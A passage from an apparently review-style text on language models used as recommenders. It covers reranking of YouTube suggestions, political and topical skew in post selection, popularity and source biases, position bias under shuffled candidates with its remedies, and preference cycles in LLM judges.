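YouTube ranked the watched video well above chance but a similar video only at chance, so it seems to use signals other than content, such as popularity, freshness or predicted engagement. The constrained prompt appears to rank the watched video less well than YouTube does, scoring 0.59 against 0.70.

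These sessions are weak evidence, though, because they come from only 18 people and the intervals for 0.59 and 0.70 overlap. The test also favours YouTube, because people may have watched a video partly because YouTube placed it near the top, and the rerankers had no such influence. The safest conclusion is that the constraints do not reduce similarity of content relative to YouTube, but whether they reduce clicks or satisfaction is unknown.

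The relevance measure captures a real signal. Embeddings and the plain prompt ranked the watched video about as high as YouTube did, using only the content. When the researchers picked the target video by its length or by scrambling its ID, the differences between the rankings almost disappeared, as they should. When they picked it by shared channel or topic labels and broke ties at random, the order of the methods stayed the same, but the differences shrank to between a quarter and a half of their original size.

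The measure probably favours the embedding method somewhat because it also relies on embeddings. To limit this, the researchers used a different company's model to choose the target. Across all sessions, the embedding method scored 0.75 when the same model did both jobs and 0.69 when different models did.

Ghasemian and colleagues did not tune the constrained prompt, so they think the loss of relevance from using it is probably an upper limit. But a single prompt shows only one point on the trade-off between relevance and reducing problematic content, and it has no explicit weight that an operator could raise gradually. The trade-off also varied by model. With the same constrained prompt, Sol's rankings were more relevant and lower in problematic content than GPT-4o-mini's.

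### Why diversity stopped at YouTube's level

The constrained prompt made the top ten more varied than the plain prompt did, but no model differed significantly from YouTube (+0.04 for GPT-4o-mini, +0.05 for Sol and −0.05 for Qwen3.8).

YouTube's order is hard to beat on variety because it is unrelated to political side. Its top ten is roughly a random sample of the 30 candidates, so it tends to be about as mixed as they are. The plain prompt made the top ten less varied by filling it with one side, and the added instructions mostly undid this. To produce a more varied top ten than YouTube's, a model would have to identify which viewpoints are rare among the candidates and choose them. The added instructions encourage this only among similarly relevant videos.

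The two added aims can also conflict. In this dataset, most conspiratorial and extremist videos leaned right, and the extremist ones were mainly in the far-right category. Ranking these videos lower can leave almost no far-right videos in the top ten, which makes the list less varied.

The constrained rankings moved away from the viewer's side. On all three models, the AUC for right-leaning videos was 0.41 to 0.46, significantly below YouTube's 0.50. A list can shift like this without covering more viewpoints. Entropy doesn't measure the shift, because a top ten that leans left gets the same score as one that leans equally far right. Some right-leaning videos moved down because the models treated them as conspiratorial or extreme, and others may have moved down to make room for different views. The published figures don't separate these causes, because one prompt contains both instructions.

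A viewer might reasonably object to either. The prompt doesn't define "legitimate" or "fact-based", so the model decides which viewpoints qualify. The hostility scorer at least has written definitions that people can dispute.

### Topic or political side?

In real histories, topic and political side are hard to separate. If someone watches conservative videos about immigration, the other immigration videos in the sidebar are usually conservative too. Ghasemian and colleagues therefore built artificial sessions in which no candidate matched the history on both topic and side. They summarised only the parts of videos that dealt with abortion, immigration or elections, and filled each history with videos on one topic from one political extreme. The candidates were videos on the same topic from the opposite extreme, and videos on the other two topics from the viewer's side.

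Suppose someone has watched ten far-left videos about abortion. A model that ranks by topic will put far-right videos about abortion first, while one that ranks by political side will put far-left videos about immigration and elections first.

On abortion and immigration, topic won for every model. The AUC for topic ranged from 0.71 to 1.00 and the AUC for side from 0.27 to 0.42, so the models ranked opposing videos above congenial ones. On elections the results were mixed:

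| Ranking of election sessions | Far-left history: topic | Far-left history: side | Far-right history: topic | Far-right history: side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Plain prompt, Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Plain prompt, Qwen3.8 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Political side clearly outweighed topic in four of the six cases with a language model. On far-left histories, the two were nearly even with Qwen3.8, and topic still outweighed side with Sol. Partisanship gained on elections in every case but did not completely displace them.

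Ghasemian and colleagues suggest that videos about elections also deal with the economy, abortion and immigration, so the topic is harder to recognise and the models rely on political side instead. Their measurements only partly support this. In the embeddings, same-topic videos were closer to the history than same-side videos by 0.19 on elections and 0.18 on immigration, so the topic stood out about equally on both, and embeddings followed topic on elections too. Another possibility is that side is part of the subject in election videos, since a video supporting a candidate and one opposing them are less obviously about the same thing than two videos on abortion law. The experiment does not show why the models followed side on elections.

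A second experiment kept the topic fixed and varied the candidates from far left to far right. Every model ranked videos from the viewer's side higher, although the prompt did not ask for this, but the size of the effect varied a lot. For far-right histories on abortion, Qwen3.8's top video averaged about 70 on a scale from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and its twentieth about 30. GPT-4o-mini's average fell only from 58 to 46. When the candidates share a topic, these models apparently treat political side as part of relevance. These tests all give the model a history to match, so they do not show how it would rank videos without one.

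### The same prompt on different models

The researchers also wrote a third prompt, which told the model to match the viewer's politics. It set out a strict order: same topic and same side first, then other topics from the same side, then the same topic from the other side, then everything else. Sol declined 590 of 600 requests with this prompt.

The detailed prompt shifted the rankings of the models that did answer towards the viewer's side, but not always as far as it specified. On immigration they prioritised side over topic, as instructed, but on abortion they still ranked same-topic videos from the other side above videos on other topics from the viewer's own side.

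Whatever makes Sol refuse openly partisan requests may also affect the rankings it does produce, which could explain its result under the plain prompt. Ghasemian and colleagues consider this possible but could not observe it. They argue that neither a model's provider nor its general ability is enough to explain its behavior. GPT-4o-mini and Sol come from the same company but behaved differently, as did Sol and Qwen3.8, which are both recent and capable. With only three models, it is hard to conclude more.

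In their list of limitations, Ghasemian and colleagues write that they observed the same pattern across all three models. This is true of relevance, political side and the constrained prompt, but not of problematic content under the plain prompt, where they treat Sol as the exception in their results section. Plain personalisation promoted problematic videos on two of the three models.

A refusal is easy to detect, and the system can fall back on the original order, but a change in the rankings produces no error message. An operator who replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.8 and kept the plain prompt would raise the AUC for videos from the viewer's own side from 0.59 to 0.71, and would notice only by measuring it. Stating the aim still matters with a cautious model, because the constrained prompt lowered Sol's AUC for problematic videos from 0.50 to 0.24.

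### How reliable is the "problematic" label?

GPT-4o-mini labelled every video as conspiratorial, extremist or neither. To check these labels, two research assistants labelled 300 videos and a third person settled their disagreements. The assistants often disagreed about what counts as conspiratorial or extremist (kappa 0.44). GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the settled labels about as well as the assistants' labels matched each other (0.41), as did those of two models from other companies (0.42 and 0.44).

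The model flagged 88% of the videos that people considered problematic, but people agreed with only 62% of its flags. Its average recall over both classes was 73%, which implies that it cleared only about 58% of the harmless videos. The prompt may partly explain the false positives, since the model was to answer "neither" only if it was confident.

The model must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless videos among all the candidates than in the test. If the rate had been 42% there too, at least 42% of the candidates would have carried the label, but in right-leaning sessions only about a fifth did. The 300 test videos were probably harder to judge than typical candidates, many of which weren't about politics. The precision of 62% therefore can't be assumed to hold for the main results, where the true figure is unknown.

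Random labelling errors would pull every AUC towards 0.5 and make the effects look smaller than they are. Systematic errors are more worrying. If GPT-4o-mini flagged heated but harmless right-wing videos as problematic, a ranking that moved right-wing videos up would also seem to promote problematic ones. Sol's results are evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. With the plain prompt, Sol moved right-leaning videos up (0.64) but not problematic ones (0.50), so the label must measure more than political leaning.

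GPT-4o-mini was also one of the rerankers, so it could wrongly label a video as conspiratorial and then rank it lower for the same mistaken reason, making the ranking look better than it was. This can't explain the main result either, because under the constrained prompt AUC fell much less for GPT-4o-mini than for the other two models.

The other labels vary in quality. GPT-4o-mini's scores for political leaning had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores. Its topic labels had 72% precision and 73% recall, and the human annotators' own agreement on topics, corrected for chance, was only 0.45.

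### Rankings that no viewer saw

The researchers took suggestions that bots had recorded, sorted them in different ways and compared the results, but nobody watched videos from the reordered lists. They can't be sure that people chose the next video from the sidebar, and the bots recorded the suggestions some time after the original viewing. In right-leaning sessions, the median gap between the tenth video and the next was seven minutes, but in about one in eight the gap was more than a day. The comparisons between methods held when the researchers kept only the sessions with short gaps.

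Changing what people see may also have little effect on what they think. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, people watched a first video and then chose from four suggestions at a time, for up to five videos. Some got suggestions mostly from the same side as the last video, and others got an even mix. The difference had limited effects on polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues found a shift in feelings towards the other party, but their treatment lasted a week and targeted hostility. Neither study tested removing conspiratorial videos, whose main harm may be false beliefs rather than dislike of the other side.

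Video makers had no reason to adapt to the rankings either. If YouTube used such a system, a channel could keep its titles and the first ten minutes of its videos moderate and put a conspiracy theory later in the video. Neither the ranking nor the "problematic" label would reflect it, because both rely on the opening of the transcript.

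## What models select when the instruction is vague

The prompts described so far gave the model something specific to use, such as a codebook or a person's viewing history. An operator could instead ask only for "informative" or "engaging" posts and let the model decide what that means. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues tested such instructions on posts from X in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (November 2026). The same four researchers had released an audit of posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit in April. In both studies, the models had strong preferences that most of the instructions did not mention, especially for posts about news and social issues. The April audit's main reported result is a preference for polarised posts, but its figures suggest that this may largely be the same preference for news.

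### Ten posts out of a hundred

In each trial of the April audit, a model received the text of 100 posts, with long posts cut to 200 characters, and chose ten. The prompt contained nothing about the reader, the authors or the number of likes. The researchers tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with six opening instructions:

| Name | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "Rank these posts." |
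| General | Recommend the posts most interesting to a general audience |
| Popular | Recommend the posts that would be most popular or viral |
| Engaging | Recommend the posts that would get the most likes, shares and comments |
| Informative | Recommend the most informative and educational posts |
| Controversial | Recommend posts that are thought-provoking or would start a debate |

Every prompt then ended with the same request to rank the posts "from most to least relevant", without saying to whom.

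Three platforms, three models and six instructions make 54 conditions. With 100 trials in each, the models produced 5,400 lists of ten, or 54,000 chosen posts out of 540,000 shown. The audit's abstract reports 540,000 top-ten selections, which is 100 times too high for the number of lists. The researchers compared the chosen posts with the whole pool. A model that chose at random would show a difference near zero on every measure.

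The toxicity of the chosen posts, which a separate classifier scored from 0 to 1, depended heavily on the instruction. Under "engaging", the chosen posts were more toxic than the pool by 0.138 with Claude, 0.120 with Gemini and 0.028 with GPT-4o Mini. Under "informative", they were less toxic by 0.103, 0.101 and 0.055 respectively. None of the prompts mentioned toxicity. The models may have associated rude posts with more replies, which is reasonable, and in that case they followed the instruction. An operator who replaces an engagement predictor with a language model and asks it for engaging posts may therefore get much the same feed.

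### Polarised posts or news posts?

Polarisation rose under nearly every instruction. The "controversial" prompt predictably caused the largest rise, but the bare "Rank these posts" caused the second largest. The table compares these rises with the change in the share of posts about news and social issues, averaged from the audit's separate figures for the three platforms.

| Instruction | Polarisation score | Share of news posts |
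|---|---|---|
| Controversial | +0.231 | +24.6 points |
| Neutral | +0.208 | +22.1 points |
| Engaging | +0.157 | +17.3 points |
| Informative | +0.149 | +12.9 points |
| General and popular, averaged | about +0.02 | +1.4 points |

(The audit's text does not state the polarisation figures for "general" and "popular". Their average follows from the other four and the overall mean.)

The two columns fall together almost row by row. The same pattern holds across platforms. Polarisation rose by 0.199 and the share of news by 18.5 points on X, compared with 0.103 and 11.4 points on Reddit, and 0.095 and 10.0 points on Bluesky.

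One explanation is that news posts really are more polarised, so a model that picks news also picks polarised posts. Another is that the polarisation score partly measures topic. For this score, the audit cites *Twitter Topic Classification* (Antypas, Ushio and colleagues, 2022), which describes a classifier that sorts tweets into 19 topics, such as sports, music and news. The classifier was not built to measure polarisation, and its training labels are noisy, since annotators agreed only modestly on the topics (Krippendorff's alpha 0.35).

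The audit contains some evidence that polarisation affects which posts a model chooses, beyond the effect of topic. A program trained to predict the model's choices relied more on a post's polarisation score than on its main topic. However, a continuous score can carry finer information than a single topic label even when both reflect the same thing. Comparing more and less polarised posts within the news category would separate the effects of polarisation and topic much better.

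The November study found that topic best predicted selection among the 25 features it measured, followed by post length, and that the models also favoured more negative and opinionated language. So there is good evidence that the models favour news and moderate evidence that they favour strong opinions. The study has no polarisation score, so the claim that they favour polarised posts as such is weaker.

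### Small percentages, large shifts

Polarisation explained on average about 5.5% of the variation in which posts the models chose, but such percentages are a poor guide to what a reader would notice. In the November study, topic explained 4.4% on average, yet under the neutral prompt the share of news was 27.6 percentage points higher among chosen posts than among those passed over. Since news made up 34.7% of the pool and the models picked only one post in ten, about 60% of the chosen posts must have been news, against 32% of the others. With posts sorted only into news and everything else, that difference explains just 3% of the variation. The percentage is low because the models pass over most news posts too.

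A random draw may not be the right standard for a good feed, though, because any useful ranking will differ from the pool it selects from. Neither study had people choose ten posts from the same hundred, and people asked for the most "relevant" posts might also prefer an election report to a post about a stranger's lunch. The studies therefore show that the models have consistent preferences, but not that these differ from what people would choose.

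They also don't show how newer models behave. The November study reused GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with 2.5 Flash. All of these are older than the leading models of late 2026. The preference for news may well persist, since models from all three companies had it, but its size could be quite different. Ghasemian and colleagues found large differences between models given identical prompts, including between two recent models.

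### A vague aim as a proxy

An operator who asks for "informative" posts probably wants readers to end up better informed. The model can't observe that outcome, so it relies on text features it associates with being informative. In the November study, one of these was a link. Whether a post contained a link explained 2.6% of the variation in selection under "informative" and at most 0.9% under any other instruction. A link is a sensible cue because it may lead to a source, but the models saw only the post and couldn't check the linked page. If a platform ranked posts this way, authors could add links to anything. The word "informative" is then a proxy for what the operator wants, and the operator may not know which features it rewards.

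"Rank these posts" is even vaguer. The prompt's only criterion is "relevant", and because it doesn't specify a reader, the models may have interpreted the word as something like public importance. The resulting order is closer to a newspaper's front page than to a neutral ranking. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that X's released code likewise leaves "slop" and "low quality" undefined.

Small changes in wording can also matter more than an operator would expect. On X posts in the April audit, asking for "most popular" lowered the share of news by 9.2 points and asking for "most engagement" raised it by 28.1, though someone planning a feed might treat the two as the same request. Wording also affected the age of the chosen authors in the November study, where the skew towards older authors was +11.5 points under "controversial" and −1.7 under "popular".

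Human raters can check a model's scores against a codebook like that of Jia and colleagues, but when the instruction is only "rank these posts", they have no right answer to check against.

### Whose posts get chosen

The models in the April audit never saw who wrote a post, yet on X they chose left-leaning authors more often than their share of the pool would predict. Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9% of the posts in the pool and, on average, about 27% of those chosen, a gain of 9.0 percentage points. Right-leaning authors fell from 43.4% to about 39%, a loss of 4.2 points. They still had the larger share, so these averages don't support the audit's description of the result as an inversion of the pool's political make-up. The gain for the left was largest under "controversial" (16.7 points) and "neutral" (14.4), and it disappeared under "popular".

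These figures depend on guesses about the post authors' politics. Two small language models read each author's profile and up to 20 posts, or more if needed, and the researchers accepted a label only if both models agreed. They could not place 36.6% of the 279 authors. The method is also somewhat circular, because the same phrase might lead those models to label an author as left-leaning and lead another model to choose the post.

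The November study avoids this problem because its 10,000 posts came from 1,000 people who had stated their politics in a survey. The table shows how much larger or smaller each group's share was among the posts the models chose than among those they didn't, when the models saw only text.

| Ideology | Share of authors | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 20.4% | +3.8 points |
| Centre-left | 20.7% | about +0.9 |
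| Centre | 31.3% | −4.9 |
| Centre-right | 17.2% | −2.4 |
| Right | 10.4% | +2.6 |

(The centre-left figure is what remains, because the differences must add up to zero.)

When people's politics were verified, those at both ends gained and those in the middle lost. Relative to its size, the right gained slightly more than the left. But with the two groups on each side combined, the left half gained 4.7 points and the right half only 0.2, so some tilt to the left remains. The two studies used different posts and authors, so better measurement may not be the only reason the tilt shrank.

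The content of the posts accounts for part of these differences. Age is the clearest example. News made up 48.7% of posts by people aged 65 and over but only 15.3% of those by 18- to 24-year-olds, so a preference for news favours older authors even if the model has no information about age. When Pagan and colleagues adjusted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the typical demographic effect shrank by about a third. Left-leaning authors still had a significant advantage with all three models, but right-leaning authors no longer had one with any. Hiding the author's identity therefore doesn't prevent the part of the unequal treatment that comes from content.

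In deployed systems, a model may also know an item's source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that several of its twelve models strongly preferred particular sources across tasks including news and shopping. In one task, models acted as a news editor and chose between three articles on the same topic, judging them by journalistic standards. The paper attributes a left-leaning skew in news recommendations to greater trust in certain outlets rather than to the articles' content. Trust in outlets can't explain the skew in the April audit, where the models saw only posts, so a system that shows both text and source could have two separate causes of political skew.

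### Popularity bias

Popularity bias is a tendency to recommend items that are already popular more often than people's interests justify. The November study measured it by adding each post's likes, reposts and details of its author's account to the prompt. When the prompt contained only the text of the posts, the number of likes explained 0.3% of the variation in what the models chose, and the average chosen post had 2.8 likes. With the added information, those figures rose to 2.3% and 7.8 likes.

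Even when the models saw only text, the posts they chose came from accounts averaging about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for the posts they passed over. When likes and reposts were visible, the average for chosen posts rose to 116,000. These averages exaggerate the effect on ordinary users, because a few huge accounts dominate the mean and half the authors had 133 followers or fewer. Two of the six instructions were also requests for popular or engaging posts, for which likes are legitimate evidence. Still, a platform that adopts a language model to move away from ranking by engagement would partly defeat that purpose by including engagement counts in the prompt.

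These counts also affected the political balance. When the prompt included engagement, account details and the authors' survey answers, the median gain for left-leaning authors rose from 4.0 to 8.2 points. Republicans went from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 2.5. Most of the additional demographic skew in the study came from the platform data, and telling the models who the authors were usually added little.

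A model may have information about which films, products and news outlets are popular even when it is given no counts. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) attributes this to associations learned in pre-training. Famous films appear in the training text far more often than obscure ones. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) found a related default in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, which often recommended mostly Western films when given no specific information about the user. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) compared language models with Google News on 24 topics and found that the models concentrated attention on fewer outlets.

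It is less clear whether language models have more popularity bias than traditional recommenders. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) concludes that the bias persists in language models, based on how often their correct and incorrect predictions involve unpopular items. This measure can't distinguish a preference for popular items from a lack of knowledge about unpopular ones. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which language models showed less popularity bias than traditional recommenders, and careful prompting reduced it further. Both findings could be true. Language models could favor popular items but do so less than traditional recommenders, which learn directly from clicks and purchases, and these are most plentiful for popular items.

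### Dates, badges and brands

Experiments that change one detail of an item and keep the rest the same give the cleanest evidence of default preferences. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added invented publication dates to text passages, left the wording unchanged, and asked seven models to rank the passages by relevance. All seven moved up the passages with newer dates. In one collection, the top half of the list became newer by about four months on average with Qwen2.5-72B, the most resistant model, and by just over a year with LLaMA3-8B, the least resistant. Recency is often useful in news, but the invented dates gave no real information about it.

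*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) studied shopping assistants given an especially open instruction, to use their "best judgment" for a typical person. Marking a product at random as sponsored made the models less likely to buy it, while a badge showing the platform's endorsement made them much more likely to. Many shoppers would share that scepticism about advertising, but the instruction mentioned neither label, and the platform could easily use its endorsement to steer the choice.

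Default preferences can override what a user has asked for. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search for items such as products, hotels and papers. They examined choices between two items, one of which met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a source the model preferred and the better one from a source it disfavoured, the model chose the worse item about two thirds of the time. When the sources were swapped, it almost never did. Hiding the source weakened the preference.

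Song and colleagues traced part of the effect to missing information. If a listing left out a detail, the model could fill the gap with assumptions about the listing's site. Supplying the detail reduced the preference, as did a prompt that countered those assumptions. By contrast, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports that source preferences persisted even when the researchers explicitly told the models to avoid them. The results are compatible if a prompt can reduce a preference without removing it. Pagan and colleagues' results also suggest that wording has limits. None of their six instructions consistently removed the demographic skew, and some reduced one difference but left another in place.

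## Shuffling the candidates: how consistent the rankings are

The candidates for a recommendation are an unordered set, so their order in the prompt should not affect the ranking. However, most current language models process text from left to right, so the first candidate can influence how the model processes the second, but not the other way round. This can cause position bias, where an item's place in the prompt influences its place in the ranking. When a model ranks 30 videos or picks ten posts out of a hundred from a single prompt, as in the two preceding cases, some of its choices may depend on the order of the list.

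In the best-controlled shuffle test so far, small open models changed the order of 15 to 21% of item pairs when the candidates were shuffled. Averaging over several shuffles reduces the problem, and scoring items one at a time removes it.

### Twenty orders of the same list

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, ran this test on film ratings from MovieLens and book reviews from Amazon. A conventional recommender picked 15, 25 or 50 candidates for each user. Each list contained at least one relevant item, meaning one the user later rated or reviewed. Three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) then ranked each list 20 times, with the candidates presented in a random order each time.

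Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The researchers avoided this randomness by reading the ranking from the probabilities that the model assigns to the candidates' labels. The same prompt then always gives the same ranking, so any difference between the 20 rankings comes from the order of the candidates in the prompt.

They used three measures. In all of them, q(i, j) is the share of runs in which item i ranks above item j.

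- Pairwise instability measures how much the preference between two items depends on where they are in the prompt. The researchers divide the prompt into regions, such as head, middle and tail, and calculate q for each combination of regions. A pair's instability is max q(i, j | regions) − min q(i, j | regions), and the final figure is the average over all pairs.
- Global inconsistency measures how badly a single ranking fits all the runs. For each pair of items, it takes the share of runs that contradict the best-fitting ranking, which is 1 − q(i, j) if that ranking puts i above j. It then averages these shares over all pairs.
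- Agreement between lists is Kendall's tau, averaged over all pairs of runs.

Suppose a model would rank three films A, B, C, but moves whichever film comes last in the prompt up one place. The six possible orders then give these rankings:

| Order in the prompt | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C, B |
| A, C, B | B, A, C |
| B, A, C | A, C, B |
| B, C, A | A, B, C |
| C, A, B | B, A, C |
| C, B, A | A, B, C |

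A beats C in all six runs, A beats B in four, and B beats C in four. If each of the three positions counts as a region, every combination of regions occurs in exactly one run, so a pair's instability is 1 if its order ever changes and 0 otherwise. Two of the three pairs change, so pairwise instability is 2/3, or 0.67. The best single ranking is A, B, C. A third of the runs reverse its order for A and B, none for A and C, and a third for B and C, so global inconsistency is (1/3 + 0 + 1/3)/3 = 0.22. The six runs form 15 pairs of runs. Three of these have a tau of 1, eight have 1/3 and four have −1/3, so the average is 0.29.

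All three measures use the same rankings, so they tend to rise and fall together, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. Pairwise instability also looks worse than it should because the 20 runs are spread over nine combinations of the three regions. Each combination gets only about two observations, so a single reversal can push a pair's instability to 0.5 or higher.

With 25 candidates and no remedy, the average tau was between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the model and dataset. A list of 25 contains 300 pairs, so two runs typically disagreed on 45 to 63 of them. The best single ranking contradicted only 10 to 14% of the pairwise results. The models therefore had fairly stable preferences, but the order of the candidates in the prompt changed the result for many pairs.

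### Remedies and their cost

Bito and colleagues compared three remedies. Bootstrapping ranks the list in three random orders, gives each item points for its place in each ranking, and sorts by the total. Iterative selection keeps the top item from each run, removes it from the list, shuffles the rest and starts again. The third remedy, adapted from a method called STELLA, first measures how a relevant item's position in the list affects where the model ranks it, using up to 150 test lists. It then runs each new list in several orders and uses these measurements to estimate which candidates are best.

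The table shows ranges over the three models and two datasets with 25 candidates. The hit rate is the share of lists with a relevant item in the top five, averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Model passes per list | Tau | Pairwise instability | Global inconsistency | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 0.58–0.70 | 0.39–0.54 | 0.10–0.14 | 37.8% |
| Bootstrapping | 3 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.24–0.33 | 0.07–0.09 | 38.1% |
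| Iterative selection | 25, in sequence | 0.76–0.83 | 0.19–0.27 | 0.06–0.08 | 37.9% |
| STELLA | Up to 10, plus calibration | 0.06–0.12 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.33–0.39 | 40.5% |

Bootstrapping looks like the best tradeoff between consistency and computation. It produces about two thirds of iterative selection's gain in tau with three passes instead of 25, and its three passes can run at the same time. Neither method changes the average hit rate much.

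STELLA had the highest hit rate in all six combinations and the worst consistency. With Mistral on films, it raised the hit rate from 48% to 55% while tau fell from 0.63 to 0.06. This is possible because the hit rate only records whether a relevant item is somewhere in the top five, and very different lists can meet that condition.

The low tau reflects changes at the top of the list as well as at the bottom, where few users would notice them. If the top five were identical in every run and the other 20 items were in random order, tau would be about 0.37, because 110 of the 300 pairs would never change. STELLA's values were below 0.13, so its top five must have changed too. An operator who tested only accuracy would choose this method, and a user could get an almost unrelated list whenever the candidates arrived in a different order. The essay graders described earlier have the opposite fault,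 so accuracy and consistency need separate tests.

A common check for position bias would also have missed the problem. It counts how often items from each position in the prompt reach the top five, and a flat curve suggests that position doesn't matter. STELLA made the curve flatter, but a program that returned the candidates in random order would make it perfectly flat, because an item would have the same chance of reaching the top five from any position.

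### Instructions, training and architecture

The easiest remedy would be to tell the model to ignore the order. Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, tried five such instructions on a version of Llama-3.2-3B that they had trained to rank films. They moved an irrelevant film through all 25 positions in the prompt and recorded its average rank at each one. Its best and worst average ranks were 3.1 places apart with the ordinary prompt and 2.9 to 3.2 places apart with the five instructions, so the instructions made almost no difference.

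Changing the model worked much better. One method adds a penalty during training whenever reordering the candidates changes their scores. Another changes the architecture, following a design from *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026). The design restricts how the candidates' texts can influence each other and gives every candidate the same position numbers, so the model has no information about which came first.

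The next table compares these methods on films. Accuracy here is nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as relevant items move towards the top of the list.

| Method | Model passes per list | Tau | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listwise model | 1 | 0.85 | 0.829 |
| Training penalty | 1 | 0.98 | 0.777 |
| Order-blind architecture | 1 | 0.99 | 0.784 |
| One item at a time | 25 | 1.00 | 0.763 |

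Both single-pass remedies reduced accuracy, especially on books, where it fell from 0.618 to 0.552 with the penalty and to 0.510 with the new architecture. On films, averaging the ordinary model's scores over 20 orders raised accuracy to 0.848, but it took 20 times the computation. A bidirectional model, which can use later text when it processes earlier text, was both more accurate (0.876) and more consistent (a tau of 0.91). It also differed from the others in size and training, so bidirectionality may not explain the improvement. Still, its result suggests that a model can rank consistently without losing accuracy.

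Order effects also matter for security, because Zhang and colleagues found that someone who controls the order of the candidates can exploit them.

### What scoring one item at a time gives up

Pointwise scoring removes order effects because the other candidates are not in the prompt. (Ties still need a fixed rule, and the model must give the same answer to the same prompt.)

A model that scores each candidate separately can't compare them directly, as it could if they were all in one prompt, so it must apply the same standard every time. On films, scoring separately lowered accuracy from 0.829 to 0.763 and required 25 passes instead of one.

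Training can make up for some of this. Zheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to score items separately. On three of four datasets, it was more accurate than DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that ranked the whole list. On the musical instruments dataset, the smaller model scored 0.564 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.512. But DeepSeek-R1 wasn't trained for this task, so the comparison doesn't show which format is better.

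Even when candidates are scored separately, the order of the user's history can affect the scores. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the histories of video game buyers, the language model's average accuracy stayed almost the same (0.596, against 0.598 in the original order). But its accuracy varied much more from shuffle to shuffle than that of two conventional recommenders (a standard deviation of 0.085, against 0.030 and 0.017). Some sensitivity to this order is desirable, because recent purchases may reveal more about a person's current interests. However, the true chronological order did not always give the best results, so part of the effect probably comes from how the model processes text.

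### Longer lists and larger models

Order effects grow with the length of the list. In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Bito, Ren and He (2025) shuffled the candidates given to Llama 3.3 70B, which is at least ten times the size of the models in their later study. When the list grew from 10 items to 30, the average tau fell from 0.71 to 0.51 for films and from 0.63 to 0.49 for books. The model generated its rankings with some randomness, so order does not explain all of this disagreement.

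With iterative selection, tau stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 for films at every list length. With 20 candidates, iterative selection raised the share of the user's favourites that reached the top five from 55% to 63% for films but lowered it from 62% to 56% for books. Selecting five films per step instead of one reduced the number of runs from 20 to 4 and lowered tau from 0.75 to 0.67, compared with 0.59 without iterative selection.

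The direction of the bias also varies. In Zheng and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 ranked the right item higher when it came first in the prompt than when it came tenth or twentieth. In Bito and colleagues' 2026 study, Llama-3.2-3B favoured films listed later. The version that Zhang and colleagues trained favoured positions between the start and the middle. An operator therefore can't correct the bias with one fixed rule, and has to measure it again after changing or retraining the model.

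None of these studies tested a leading model of 2026. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek-R1, still showed order effects in 2025 despite its size and step-by-step reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also found no steady improvement with size among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but these are small by current standards. Newer models may well be more consistent, and an operator can check this with a shuffle test.

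### Preference cycles

Pairwise scoring has its own kind of inconsistency, the cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking fits all the answers. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) measured how often cycles occur when language models act as judges of other systems' output. They used 30 articles, each summarised by eight systems, rather than recommendations, so the rates could be quite different for a feed.

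The judges were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-3.1. They compared every pair of summaries of an article for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three, and the cycle rate is the share of these groups in which the preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Coin flips would give an average rate of 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

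The rates ranged from 0.8% to 4.1%, depending on the judge and criterion, but between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar conclude that inconsistency is serious on particular articles despite the low overall rates.

For some judges, chance explains most of this contrast. Each article has 56 groups of three, so a cycle rate of 0.8% would produce at least one cycle in about 36% of articles if cycles occurred independently. Llama had this rate on coherence, and 33% of its articles had a cycle. Mistral's results on the same criterion support the conclusion better because its cycles were concentrated in fewer articles. Its rate of 4.1% would have affected about 90% of articles if the cycles were spread at random, but only 50% had any. In the worst article, 17 of the 56 groups were cycles, close to the maximum of 20 for eight items. An operator could not tell from an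 overall rate that some lists are this inconsistent.

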